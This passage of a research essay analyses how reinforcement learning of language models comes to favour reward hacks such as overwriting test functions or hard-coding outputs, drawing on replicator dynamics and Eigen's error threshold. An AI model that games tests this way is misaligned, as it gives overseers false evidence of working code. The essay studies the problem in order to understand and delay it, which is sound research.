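So an exploit's initial frequency measures how often the model tries it at the start of training, and training on ordinary problems can make these attempts more common before any exploit has earned much reward.

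### More rollouts at the same temperature

Unlike raising the temperature, sampling more rollouts per prompt produces more exploit attempts without adding mistakes to them, so it isolates the effect of having more attempts. Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt and found that larger numbers can make onset earlier.

The GRPO formula shows when this should happen. Suppose an exploit has a small probability *p* and every other rollout in a group of *G* fails. The exploit then appears in a fraction *Gp* of the groups, with an advantage of √(*G* − 1). Averaging over groups, the exploit's logit rises per step by

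$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \ell] \approx \eta\,p\,\sqrt{G-1}$$

Increasing the group from 16 to 64 rollouts roughly doubles this push, from 3.9η*p* to 7.9η*p*. If a fraction *q* of the rollouts solve the problem honestly, the advantage of a lone exploit is instead close to √((1 − *q*)/*q*), and the average push no longer depends on the group size. More rollouts then make the exploit's growth steadier but not faster on average. Supply should therefore matter most on problems the model almost never solves.

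Deng and colleagues measured onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt draws four times as many samples as one with 16, so onset at an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean fewer samples in total. The range of rollout counts is also narrow compared with that of temperature. Quadrupling the rollouts quadruples the attempts, whereas raising *T* from 0.7 to 1 multiplied them by about 18 in the earlier worked example.

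The order of the problems affects how much correct answers compete with an exploit, not how often the model samples the exploit. Onset came earlier when the model trained on easy problems first than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, and that few correct answers on those problems compete with an exploit the model has already discovered. The formula is consistent with this explanation, since an exploit's average push is four times as large on a problem that the model solves 20 percent of the time as on one that it solves 80 percent of the time. Compared with four standard orderings, four that the team designed by hand and picked with a simulator delayed onset by 97 percent on average and slightly improved honest accuracy before onset.

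### Models that know the exploit and models that don't

Two projects with Qwen3 models reached nearly opposite results. *Steering RL Training* tested the 4-billion-parameter model with the same overwriting loophole that Deng and colleagues used. Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in only 0.09 percent of answers. In every observed run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. With 256 rollouts per step, that initial rate gives one attempt every four or five steps, so discovery should have taken a small part of the run and growth nearly all of it. Extra attempts could still have sped up the growth.

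EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under many variations of the training method. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and put hints in the problem descriptions from which a model could in principle work out each exploit. In one run, the gap between the exploitable score and a secure score grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest mistakes in code that weak tests failed to catch. The models did learn to hack when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

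Several differences could explain the contrast. In the overwriting environment, one trick works on every problem, and the prompt names the function to overwrite. EleutherAI divided its problems among 26 tricks, so success with one helped little with the others. The group also suspects that Qwen3 does not readily generalise hacking, and it tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written examples. After training on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of 13 unfamiliar kinds when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent and Qwen3 fewer than 5 percent. The unprompted rate matters because ordinary training can reinforce only the hacks a model tries without being told to.

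Researchers can also raise that supply before reinforcement learning starts. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model knowledge of particular hacks through synthetic documents or the prompt, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments that were open to those hacks. The model learned to use them. Similarly, one of the two main hacking models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) began to hack only after preparatory fine-tuning. Prior knowledge thus has a more focused effect than temperature.

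### How an exploit spreads from one problem to another

If the runs in *Steering RL Training* used about as many problems as the overwriting set of Deng and colleagues, the model must have learned the exploit on some problems and applied it to most of the others. That set has 992 problems, so at 16 per step one pass takes 62 steps, and each problem would have come up only once or twice by the time hacking took over. At the starting rate of 0.09 percent, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.4 percent chance of containing even one attempt, so learning the exploit separately on every problem would be very slow.

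The simulator that Deng and colleagues built, SimHack, includes this transfer explicitly. It sorts the answers to each problem into correct, hacking and other, and tracks Δ, the change in the log-odds of hacking on that problem since training began. It does the same for correct answers. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t)$$

Both *A* and *b* depend on the whole batch of rollouts. The multiplicative term *A* amplifies or reverses changes that training has already made, and the additive term *b* introduces new ones. Because Δ starts at zero, the first change on every problem must come from *b*. Each problem has a learned vector for the influence it sends and another for the influence it receives. To compute *b* for a problem, the simulator averages the sending vectors of the sampled rollouts, weighted by advantage, and takes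 the inner product with that problem's receiving vector. A successful hack on one problem can therefore raise the log-odds of hacking on a problem outside the batch.

Adding to log-odds multiplies the odds, so transfer raises an exploit's probability fastest in absolute terms when the exploit is already fairly likely. A total increase of 7 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.1 percent to 52 percent, but raises one in a million only to about 0.1 percent. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same pattern from the training update. The change in an answer's probability is its current probability times a sum over the sampled answers, in which a kernel measures how strongly training on one answer affects another.

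Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict results for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter one. Its error in the median onset averaged 11.3 percent, less than half the error from using five real runs, and its ranking of the recipes correlated with the true ranking at 0.85. Both methods have an error of exactly zero for the lowest learning rate, which lowers both averages, probably because no run reached onset and all were recorded at the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the real runs. SimHack's advantage suggests that starting rates become useful once they are combined with a model of competition and transfer.

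The fitted values of *b* also indicate which problems spread hacking most. In the lazy environment, one of the highest-ranked was a grid-colouring problem that the model had answered with three hard-coded results and a zero for every other input. *Steering RL Training* provides experimental evidence for a related kind of transfer. When a perfect detector excluded every successful hack from the updates, hacking still rose to 0.9 percent. Answers that solved the problem but also defined their own test function had stayed in training, and reinforcing them preserved the model's tendency to overwrite the test function.

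Transfer favours exploits that work on many problems. Suppose that a success with a general exploit on one problem raises its log-odds on every other problem by 1 percent as much as on that problem. Across 992 problems, the exploit then receives about ten times as much reinforcement on each problem from the others as from the problem itself, while an exploit that works on only one problem receives none from the others. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of this effect to compare reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning, with skills learned separately in each environment. If reward-seeking brings some advantage and transfers at least as well as the separate skills, adding more varied environments can compensate for a lower starting probability. A plot of the number of environments needed against that probability is close to a straight line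 on logarithmic axes.

The toy model has not been fitted to real training runs, and it assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not help the reward-seeking strategy, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives the idea stronger support. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments. A general exploit can therefore be rarer on each problem than a specific one and still take over, because a single early success reinforces it across many problems.

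### Direct tests of temperature and entropy

No published experiment appears to have varied the rollout temperature or the entropy coefficient during training and measured when an exploit began. Deng and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 throughout. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) varied it early and late in training, but recorded reward and accuracy on mathematics. *Countdown-Code* varied it only when sampling from models that had finished training. The evidence that more attempts make an exploit start sooner is therefore indirect.

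The closest experiment is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026). They turned a set of small grid worlds into text games where the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score for safe behaviour. In one game, a boat should complete laps of a circuit but can collect reward by stepping on and off a single tile. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with several entropy coefficients. Small coefficients had no visible effect, and training broke down at 0.1. Finer credit assignment and prompts that encouraged exploration did not eliminate the reward hacking either.

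That result is only indirect evidence about onset. The models already favoured the rewarded shortcut when training began, and they failed to find the safe alternative. More entropy should help a model discover whichever behaviour is rare, so in these games it would have worked against the exploit. It did not, perhaps because the useful range of coefficients is narrow or because the safe alternative required too many unlikely moves in a row.

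*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the supply argument. It first trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, varying the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then trained them with reinforcement learning against a learned reward. The models with heavier penalties had lower entropy and hacked the reward faster. The paper suggests this happened because their answers were further from those the reward model had trained on, which made its scores less reliable. This kind of exploit differs from overwriting a test, because a learned reward can give wrong scores to answers the model already produces often, and then there is no rare exploit to discover. The penalty also changed the content of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that lower entropy alone caused the faster hacking.

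A direct test with ten keyword runs at each of three temperatures would cost about $20, based on Prime Intellect's report that one run costs $0.64 and takes half an hour. The same 30 runs in the overwriting environment with the 0.6-billion-parameter model would need about 400 GPU-hours. Running both would help separate the two effects of temperature. Errors within an answer would delay the coding exploit far more than the keyword, because an overwritten test function has to run, while a keyword counts even in a garbled story.

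## The entropy bonus as a mutation term in the learning equation

Until someone runs that test, predictions about the entropy bonus have to come from theory, and the usual starting point is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology. Let *x_i* be the probability that a rollout uses behaviour *i*, *r_i* the reward for that behaviour and *r̄* the average reward over all behaviours. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

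so a behaviour's share grows in proportion to its reward above average. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. An entropy bonus with coefficient τ adds a second part:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\big[(r_i - \bar r) - \tau(\ln x_i + H)\big], \qquad H = -\sum_j x_j \ln x_j$$

Several researchers call the second part of the equation mutation. Like mutation, it opposes selection and keeps behaviours varied. But it does very little to increase a behaviour that is almost absent, such as an undiscovered exploit.

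### What each part does

The factor *x_i* outside the bracket makes growth proportional to the current share, just as a common variant leaves more offspring than a rare one with the same fitness. The first part inside the bracket is selection. In the second part, −ln *x_i* measures how surprising the behaviour is, and *H* is the average surprise. The bonus acts like an extra reward of τ ln(1/*x_i*), so a behaviour's share grows if its total reward, including this bonus, exceeds the average total. When all rewards are equal, a behaviour gains share only if *x_i* is below e^(−*H*). The same threshold determines whether a small rise in temperature makes a token more likely.

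With τ = 0.01, the entropy bonus adds about 0.14 to the reward for a behaviour that appears in one rollout in a million. In the coding environment of Deng and colleagues, overwriting the tests earns 3 points more than failing, so selection is much stronger than the bonus once that reward enters the update. But the replicator equation assumes that every behaviour is rewarded at every moment, however rare it is. In a real batch, an exploit that appears in no rollout earns no reward, and the bonus may be the only part of the update that raises its probability.

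The effect of the coefficient τ depends on its size relative to the rewards. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, note that rescaling the payoffs has the same effect as changing the temperature in their version of the equation. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, so the strength of τ relative to the original rewards depends on their spread. If all rewards in a group are equal, only the bonus has an effect.

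### How the entropy term came to be called mutation

Researchers connected reinforcement learning to the replicator equation before anyone interpreted the entropy bonus as mutation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), a survey, describes Cross learning, one of the simplest learning rules. After an action earns a reward *r* between 0 and 1, the learner raises that action's probability *x* by *r*(1 − *x*) and shrinks the other probabilities to compensate. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that with very small steps this rule follows the replicator equation.

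The entropy term came from Q-learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate *Q_i* of each action's reward and moves it towards the rewards it receives. With Boltzmann exploration, the learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(*Q_i*/*T*). If the learning rate is α and the learner updates every estimate together, then

$$\frac{dQ_i}{dt} = \alpha(r_i - Q_i)$$

Differentiating the probabilities gives

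$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\,x_i\big[(r_i-\bar r) - (Q_i-\bar Q)\big]$$

and *Q_i* − *Q̄* equals *T*(ln *x_i* + *H*), because *Q_i*/*T* and ln *x_i* differ only by a constant. Apart from the overall speed α/*T*, this is the replicator equation with an entropy bonus, and the exploration temperature *T* takes the place of τ.

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived the same term but did not call it mutation. In their model, each estimate decays at its own rate, and the entropy term represents this loss of memory. If the decay rate is zero, the term disappears, even though the learners still choose actions at random through softmax.

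The mutation reading appeared a year later, when Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, linked exploitation and exploration in Q-learning to selection and mutation. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, argued that the second part of the equation must be the mutation mechanism because the first part is exactly the replicator equation. They added that mutation tends to increase entropy and that both mutation and exploration provide variety. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta argue similarly, showing that the second part alone increases the system's entropy.

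Mutation and the entropy bonus both increase entropy, but so do many other processes. In *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, Galstyan (2009) extended the learning equation to actions chosen from a continuous range, such as bids in an auction. He calls the second part of the equation an "entropy (mutation) term" at one point, but later writes that it has no direct analogue in population biology. He also contrasts it with models that represent mutation as diffusion, in which strategies change into similar ones. The entropy term depends only on how probable a behaviour is, not on its similarity to other behaviours, so it treats a slightly altered solution and a string of nonsense alike if they are equally rare.

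*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) still presents the equation as replicator-mutator dynamics and describes the entropy part as mutation that pushes towards the uniform distribution. The paper adds that the equation is exact only for frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the action it has just taken, so its value estimates for rare actions change slowly. The adjusted version compensates by dividing each update by the action's probability. The equation can therefore describe a learning rule exactly even though "mutation" is an analogy.

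### True mutation adds a constant inflow

Biologists have a standard equation with mutation in it, the replicator-mutator equation. One common form is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i(r_i-\bar r) + \mu(c_i - x_i)$$

μ is the mutation rate and *c_i* is the fraction of mutants that turn into type *i*. Type *i* loses μ*x_i* and gains μ*c_i*. The gain does not depend on *x_i*, so an absent type still appears. The entropy term, however, adds roughly τ*x_i* ln(1/*x_i*), which falls to zero as *x_i* does.

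In the table, τ = μ = 0.01 and the mutants are spread evenly over 1,000 types. The entropy column omits *H*, which is close to zero when one behaviour dominates.

| Current share | Gain per unit of time from the entropy term | Net gain from true mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
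| 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

When a behaviour's share is one in a million, mutation adds about 70 times as much to it per unit of time as the entropy term does. The difference in waiting time is smaller because the gain from the bonus compounds. With equal rewards, the bonus shrinks the logarithm of the ratio between any two shares at rate τ. A behaviour that starts at one millionth of the dominant one's share therefore takes about 40 units of time to reach one ten-thousandth of it, compared with about ten under mutation.

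These figures depend on the number of types. With more than about 72,000 types, each receives so few of the mutants that the entropy term adds more to a type with a share of 10⁻⁶. A language model can write far more than 72,000 different answers, so evenly spread mutation would hardly ever produce one particular long exploit either. Softmax also never makes a probability exactly zero. In practice, therefore, the entropy term and mutation differ in degree, but the difference is large for extremely rare behaviours.

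Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, worked out what a learner would need in order to imitate true mutation. Their learner adds up the past rewards of each action and applies softmax to the totals. They proved that in continuous time it follows the replicator-mutator equation if each action also receives an extra reward of

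$$\mu\left(\frac{c_i}{x_i}-1\right)$$

With the numbers in the table, this extra reward is about 10 for a share of one in a million, compared with 0.14 from the entropy bonus. It grows as 1/*x_i*, fast enough to cancel the factor *x_i* outside the bracket. The logarithm in the entropy bonus grows too slowly to cancel that factor.

Adding μ∑*c_i* ln *x_i* to the training objective gives the same mutation term, and supervised training on examples drawn from *c* maximises that sum. Mixing written examples into reinforcement learning would therefore resemble mutation more closely than an entropy bonus does. It would also let a developer choose which behaviours to supply.

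In *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024) based two learning rules on true mutation. The first is Cross learning with an extra step that moves every action's probability a little towards *c*, including actions the learner did not take. They proved that it follows the replicator-mutator equation when the learning rate is small. The second uses softmax and adds a bonus proportional to *c_i*/*x_i*, but only for the action just taken. They have no such proof for this rule, and it seemed more sensitive to the learning rate. Very large, very rare bonuses make learning noisy, a problem that also affects entropy bonuses estimated from samples.

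*Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) derives two kinds of mutation from learning rules in which players make mistakes. Additive mutation, the kind in the equation above, converts existing individuals at a fixed rate. Multiplicative mutation changes offspring, so successful parents produce more mutants. Adding a constant to every reward changes the dynamics under multiplicative mutation but not under additive mutation. It also has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, so additive mutation is the better comparison for a bonus inside the update. The error threshold comes from multiplicative mutation.

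When learners form an actual population, mutation can be a separate process. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models small robots that copy policies from more successful neighbours. Its equation represents mutation as a slow random drift in the policies' parameters, which can produce values that no robot had before.

### The bonus is weaker still under softmax policy gradient

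Language models do not follow the replicator equation exactly. Their training is closer to softmax policy gradient, which changes the logits in the direction that most increases the objective. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed that this multiplies the push on an action's logit by the action's probability. With an entropy bonus, the logit *z_i* changes as

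$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = x_i\big[(r_i-\bar r)-\tau(\ln x_i+H)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but it gives the logit's rate of change rather than the share's. Converting a change in the logit into a change in the share multiplies by *x_i* a second time.

Comparing the policy gradient with Cross learning shows where the two factors come from. The first comes from sampling, because under either rule the learner tries an action with probability *x_i*. The second arises because the policy gradient updates the action's logit, while Cross learning updates its probability directly. Suppose the learner tries an action whose probability is one in a million, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. Cross learning adds 0.01 to the probability, raising it to about 1 percent. The policy gradient with an advantage of 1 adds 0.01 to the logit, which raises the probability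 by only 1 percent of its value, to 1.01 in a million.

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that a single update moves the chosen action's logit in proportion to one minus the action's probability, so a rare action receives almost the full push when the policy samples it. Its probability still grows slowly, because the policy seldom samples it and each push changes a tiny probability by only a small percentage. The average GRPO push on a rare exploit, given earlier as η*p*√(*G* − 1), is also proportional to the probability *p* of sampling it.

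Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy-gradient learner adapted slowly after the switch because tails had become improbable. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the learner's regret (its shortfall against the best fixed action) grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, a rule that adds rewards straight to the logits and becomes the replicator equation in continuous time, kept its regret nearly constant. Both learners saw the reward of every action in every round, so the extra factor caused the slow adaptation, not a failure to sample tails.

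At τ = 0.01, an entropy bonus directly raises the logit of a one-in-a-million behaviour by only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per unit of time. The behaviour can gain more when the bonus lowers the dominant behaviour's logit, which raises the probability of everything else. In the earlier policy with one token at 0.95 and fifty at 0.001, an additional token at one in a million gains about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in probability per unit of time, roughly 40 times less than under the replicator equation and 3,000 times less than under the true mutation in the table. If the policy is certain apart from this one rare token, the gain falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

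Under policy gradient, the entropy bonus mostly lowers the probability of the most likely token instead of raising the probabilities of the rarest ones. In the 51-token example, every rare token gains about 0.3 percent of its current probability per unit of time, whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. These figures apply when each logit is a separate parameter. In a real network, shared weights and optimisers such as Adam can make a rare token's probability change faster or slower.

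A developer could remove the extra factor by skipping the part of the gradient that passes through softmax, as Hennes and colleagues did in a method they called Neural Replicator Dynamics. This makes the gradient estimates noisier, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. When a learner receives rewards only for the actions it samples, an unbiased estimate has to divide by the action's probability. In softmax policy gradient this division cancels against the extra factor, but in the replicator version it remains, so a single observation of a one-in-a-million action is multiplied by a million.

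### Bonuses over the full vocabulary and bonuses from samples

Training code can calculate the entropy at a position from the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. The bonus then changes the logit of token *v* in proportion to

$$-\tau\,\pi(v)\big[\ln\pi(v)+H(\pi)\big]$$

at every position that a rollout reaches, whether or not any rollout chose *v* there, and even if top-p or top-k sampling excludes it.

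To save memory, the code can avoid storing all these probabilities and use only the token *u* that the sampler drew. The average of its surprise, −ln π(*u*), equals the entropy, so the code can treat τ times this surprise as an extra reward for that token. Averaged over many draws without truncation, the update is the same as with the full vocabulary, but its timing is very different. A token with probability one in a million gets a push of about 0.14 when the sampler draws it, and almost nothing otherwise. With 4,096 rollouts passing through the position at each step, the sampler draws it in only about 0.4 percent of steps. A sampled bonus therefore does little to help the model find an exploit for the first time, and mainly strengthens the update after the exploit has appeared.

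A third version looks similar but has no effect on average. If the code adds τ times the sampled surprise to the objective and differentiates it directly, without treating it as a reward, the update lowers the logit of each sampled token and slightly raises all the others. This is equivalent to subtracting τ from every token's advantage. The update lowers the logits of frequent tokens more often, but it also raises them whenever the sampler draws another token, and the two effects cancel exactly on average. The mistake would be easy to miss because the logged entropy estimate would still be correct.

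Even the full-vocabulary bonus covers all possible choices only for the next token. Suppose an exploit needs two improbable choices, each with probability 0.001. The bonus can raise the probability of the first, but it directly affects the second only in rollouts that have already made the first, about four of the 4,096 per step. The code doesn't calculate entropy for continuations that no rollout has reached, although shared weights may carry some of the bonus's effect to them.

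A bonus on the surprise of the whole answer would include both choices, but it wouldn't favour the exploit either. Two choices with probability 0.001 each add 13.8 nats, or 0.138 of reward at τ = 0.01, and two odd variable names with the same probabilities add just as much. A single token from the tail of the vocabulary in the earlier example, with probability five in a billion, adds 19.1 nats and may ruin the code. The policy can also get its bonus without changing strategy. Choosing evenly among fifty variable names gives 3.9 nats of entropy, while choosing evenly between solving the problem and overwriting the tests gives 0.69.

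### Whether temperature or the bonus is closer to mutation

In Boltzmann Q-learning, the temperature and the entropy coefficient are the same parameter. The estimates *Q_i* stay close to actual rewards, so dividing them by *T* has a permanent effect. A language model's logits are not tied to rewards in this way. When the sampler and the learner both divide by *T*, training can enlarge the logits until the division no longer matters. An entropy bonus keeps pushing the logits closer together for as long as it is in the objective.

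The entropy bonus is closer to mutation than sampling temperature is in how its changes persist, because it alters the weights throughout training and later rollouts inherit the changes.

Temperature is closer to mutation than the entropy bonus is in how it supplies rare variants. Raising *T* from 1 to 1.5 turns a probability ratio of one in a million into one in ten thousand in the next batch. A full-vocabulary bonus of 0.01 would need about 40 units of time to produce the same increase under the replicator equation, and about 1,500 under softmax policy gradient at the starting rate of the 51-token example. This supply matters more than persistence for the first appearance of an exploit, because selection makes the change heritable once a rollout has earned the reward. Temperature is therefore the better stand-in for the mutation rate in studying how soon a model finds an exploit, while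 the entropy bonus is better for studying how much variety survives selection.

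## When noise overwhelms selection: the error threshold

Above the error threshold, mutation destroys the fittest sequence faster than selection can multiply it. Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, calculated this threshold for molecules that copy themselves. A similar calculation for a model that carries out a strategy token by token predicts that noisy sampling can favour short exploits over long honest solutions.

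### Eigen's model of copying with errors

Consider a large population of molecules, each a sequence of *L* units. One sequence, called the master, leaves σ copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves. The copying process gets each unit wrong with probability *u*, so the probability of copying a whole sequence correctly is

$$Q = (1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

This probability is the fidelity. In one of Eigen's examples, with 100 units and an error rate of 1 percent, 37 percent of the copies are perfect. Any particular sequence with one error makes up about 0.12 percent of the copies, and any particular sequence with two errors about 0.0004 percent.

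Let *x* be the master's share of the population. In the next generation it contributes σ*Qx* accurate copies to a total of σ*x* + (1 − *x*). If mutants almost never turn back into the master, its share stays constant at

$$x = \frac{\sigma Q - 1}{\sigma - 1}$$

Eigen derived an equivalent expression for continuous growth, which takes this form when all sequences break down at the same rate. The table applies it to a master sequence of 100 units that copies twice as fast as the other sequences.

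| Error rate per unit | Fidelity | Master's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.003 | 74% | 48% |
| 0.005 | 61% | 21% |
| 0.006 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.0069 | 50% | 0.1% |

The master persists only if σ*Q* is greater than 1. For small error rates this means

$$u < \frac{\ln \sigma}{L}$$

and the right-hand side is the error threshold, about 0.0069 in this example. Crossing it does not have to kill the population. The molecules go on copying, but their descendants drift away from the master and scatter over the possible sequences, of which there are about 10⁶⁰ for 100 units of four kinds. Eigen and Peter Schuster later called the master and its surrounding cloud of mutants a quasispecies.

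Eigen also read the condition as a limit on length, since a sequence cannot be much longer than (ln σ)/*u*. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the copying advantage σ. At an error rate of 0.001, a master that copies twice as fast as its rivals can have about 690 units, and one that copies 1,000 times as fast can have about 6,900. Accuracy has a much stronger effect, because halving the error rate doubles the maximum length.

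Population geneticists also had a theory of the balance between mutation and selection. Wilke (2005) points out that it is mathematically equivalent to quasispecies theory and that separate schools of research developed the two. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) connects them with simple models and describes the error threshold as the most novel property of quasispecies.

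### Long answers and short exploits

Sampling noise can spoil an answer much as copying errors spoil a genetic sequence. A token is critical if a mistake in it ruins the answer. If the sampler gets each critical token wrong with probability ε, an answer with *K* critical tokens survives with probability (1 − ε)^*K*.

With 2,000 critical tokens, an answer survives 82 percent of the time at ε = 0.0001 but 13.5 percent of the time at ε = 0.001. An exploit with 50 critical tokens still survives 95 percent of the time at the higher rate. These token counts are illustrative, but an exploit plausibly has fewer critical tokens than an answer in the coding environment of Deng and colleagues, where a test function that accepts everything takes only a few lines.

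Temperature affects ε. In the next table, the correct version of each critical token has probability 0.9999 at *T* = 1, and ten wrong versions have 0.00001 each.

| Temperature | Error rate per critical token | Survival with 2,000 critical tokens | Survival with 50 critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0000007 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.0001 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.0007 | 26% | 97% |
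| 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.01% | 79% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 reduces the long answer's successes by more than two-thirds and the short answer's by less than 3 percent.

To find the counterpart of the error threshold, suppose that a failed attempt earns nothing and that a successful honest solution earns σ times as much as a successful exploit. The honest strategy has the higher average reward only if

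$$\varepsilon < \frac{\ln \sigma}{K_{\text{honest}} - K_{\text{exploit}}}$$

In the coding environment both routes earn 3.5, so σ is 1 and the threshold is zero. Any noise therefore gives the shorter strategy the higher average reward. The half point for code that compiles does not change this order if failed attempts at both strategies usually compile. If the honest solution has 2,000 critical tokens and the exploit has 50, doubling the reward for honest solutions would keep their average reward higher up to an error rate of about 0.0004. Multiplying the reward by ten would raise that limit to about 0.0012.

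Noise can therefore favour short exploits over long honest solutions even when the reward does not. This is a prediction of the model, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. The advantage depends on length, so a short honest answer to an easy problem would have the same advantage over an exploit that needed several hundred lines of working code.

### When the length effect disappears

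Truncation can remove most of these errors. Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.95 keeps only the correct token at every critical position in the table, even at *T* = 1.5, because that token has more than 95 percent of the probability. Deng and colleagues used this setting, so in their runs sampling noise could cause mistakes only at positions where the model was less certain. The length effect should be strongest when a developer samples at high temperature without truncation.

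Models can also correct their mistakes before finishing an answer. If a model repairs 90 percent of its critical errors, an error rate of 0.001 effectively falls to 0.0001, and the long answer's chance of survival rises from 13.5 to 82 percent. The exploit with 50 critical tokens improves only from 95 to 99.5 percent, so correction removes most of its advantage over the long answer. Similarly, Eigen concluded that copying in evolution must become more accurate as sequences carry more information, and he gave checking by enzymes as an example of how this can happen. Living cells use such enzymes to maintain sequences of millions of units.

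Training also lowers the error rate ε. Wrong tokens appear more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so the update tends to make them less likely. The mutation rate *u* is fixed in Eigen's model, but ε can fall throughout a training run unless something such as an entropy bonus prevents this.

### Rivals, partial credit and chance

Eigen's simple formula assumes a fitness landscape with one sharp peak, where the master sequence copies quickly and every other sequence copies at the same slower rate, however closely it resembles the master. Other landscapes can move the threshold or remove it.

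If no mutant can copy itself, σ is infinite and the master's share equals *Q*. Mutants can never displace the master, although the population dies out if each master leaves fewer than one accurate copy on average. Training resembles this case when an honest solution is the only behaviour that earns reward. Even if noise spoils 99 percent of attempts, the remaining 1 percent have a positive advantage whenever they appear, so the update still reinforces them. Noise slows learning, but only a rival that also earns reward, such as an exploit, can displace the honest strategy.

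Partial credit makes the threshold independent of sequence length. Suppose each wrong unit reduces a sequence's copying rate by a fraction *s*, whatever the other units are. The share of sequences with the correct unit at any given position is then 1 − *u*/*s*, so selection can maintain the correct units as long as *u* is below *s*. With *s* = 0.05, *u* = 0.003 and 100 units, only 0.2 percent of the population are perfect copies of the master, but a sequence has just six errors on average.

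A programming reward that requires every test to pass is closer to the sharp peak, since one wrong token can eliminate the whole reward. A reward for each test passed may be closer to the smooth landscape if an error in one part of the program leaves the other parts working. By this reasoning, partial credit should protect long honest solutions from noise, though it may also create new exploits that earn only some of the points.

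Alves and Fontanari (1996), in *A population genetics approach to the quasispecies model*, found that even a single sharp peak produces a sharp threshold only when the peak is below a maximum height and the molecule is above a minimum length. For example, if a sequence of three units, each of two possible kinds, were copied completely at random, one copy in eight would still match the master. A master that copied more than eight times as fast as the rest would therefore satisfy σ*Q* > 1 even with random copying. A very short exploit with a large reward advantage may likewise become less common as noise increases without a sharp threshold.

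A small population can lose the master by chance, so its practical error threshold is lower. Nowak and Schuster analysed this effect in 1989. In the example with σ = 2 and 100 units, an error rate of 0.0068 leaves the master with an expected share of 1.1 percent, which is only 11 molecules in a population of 1,000. If those are lost, mutation is very unlikely to produce the master again. A policy is less vulnerable to this kind of loss because a strategy missing from one batch can still appear in the next.

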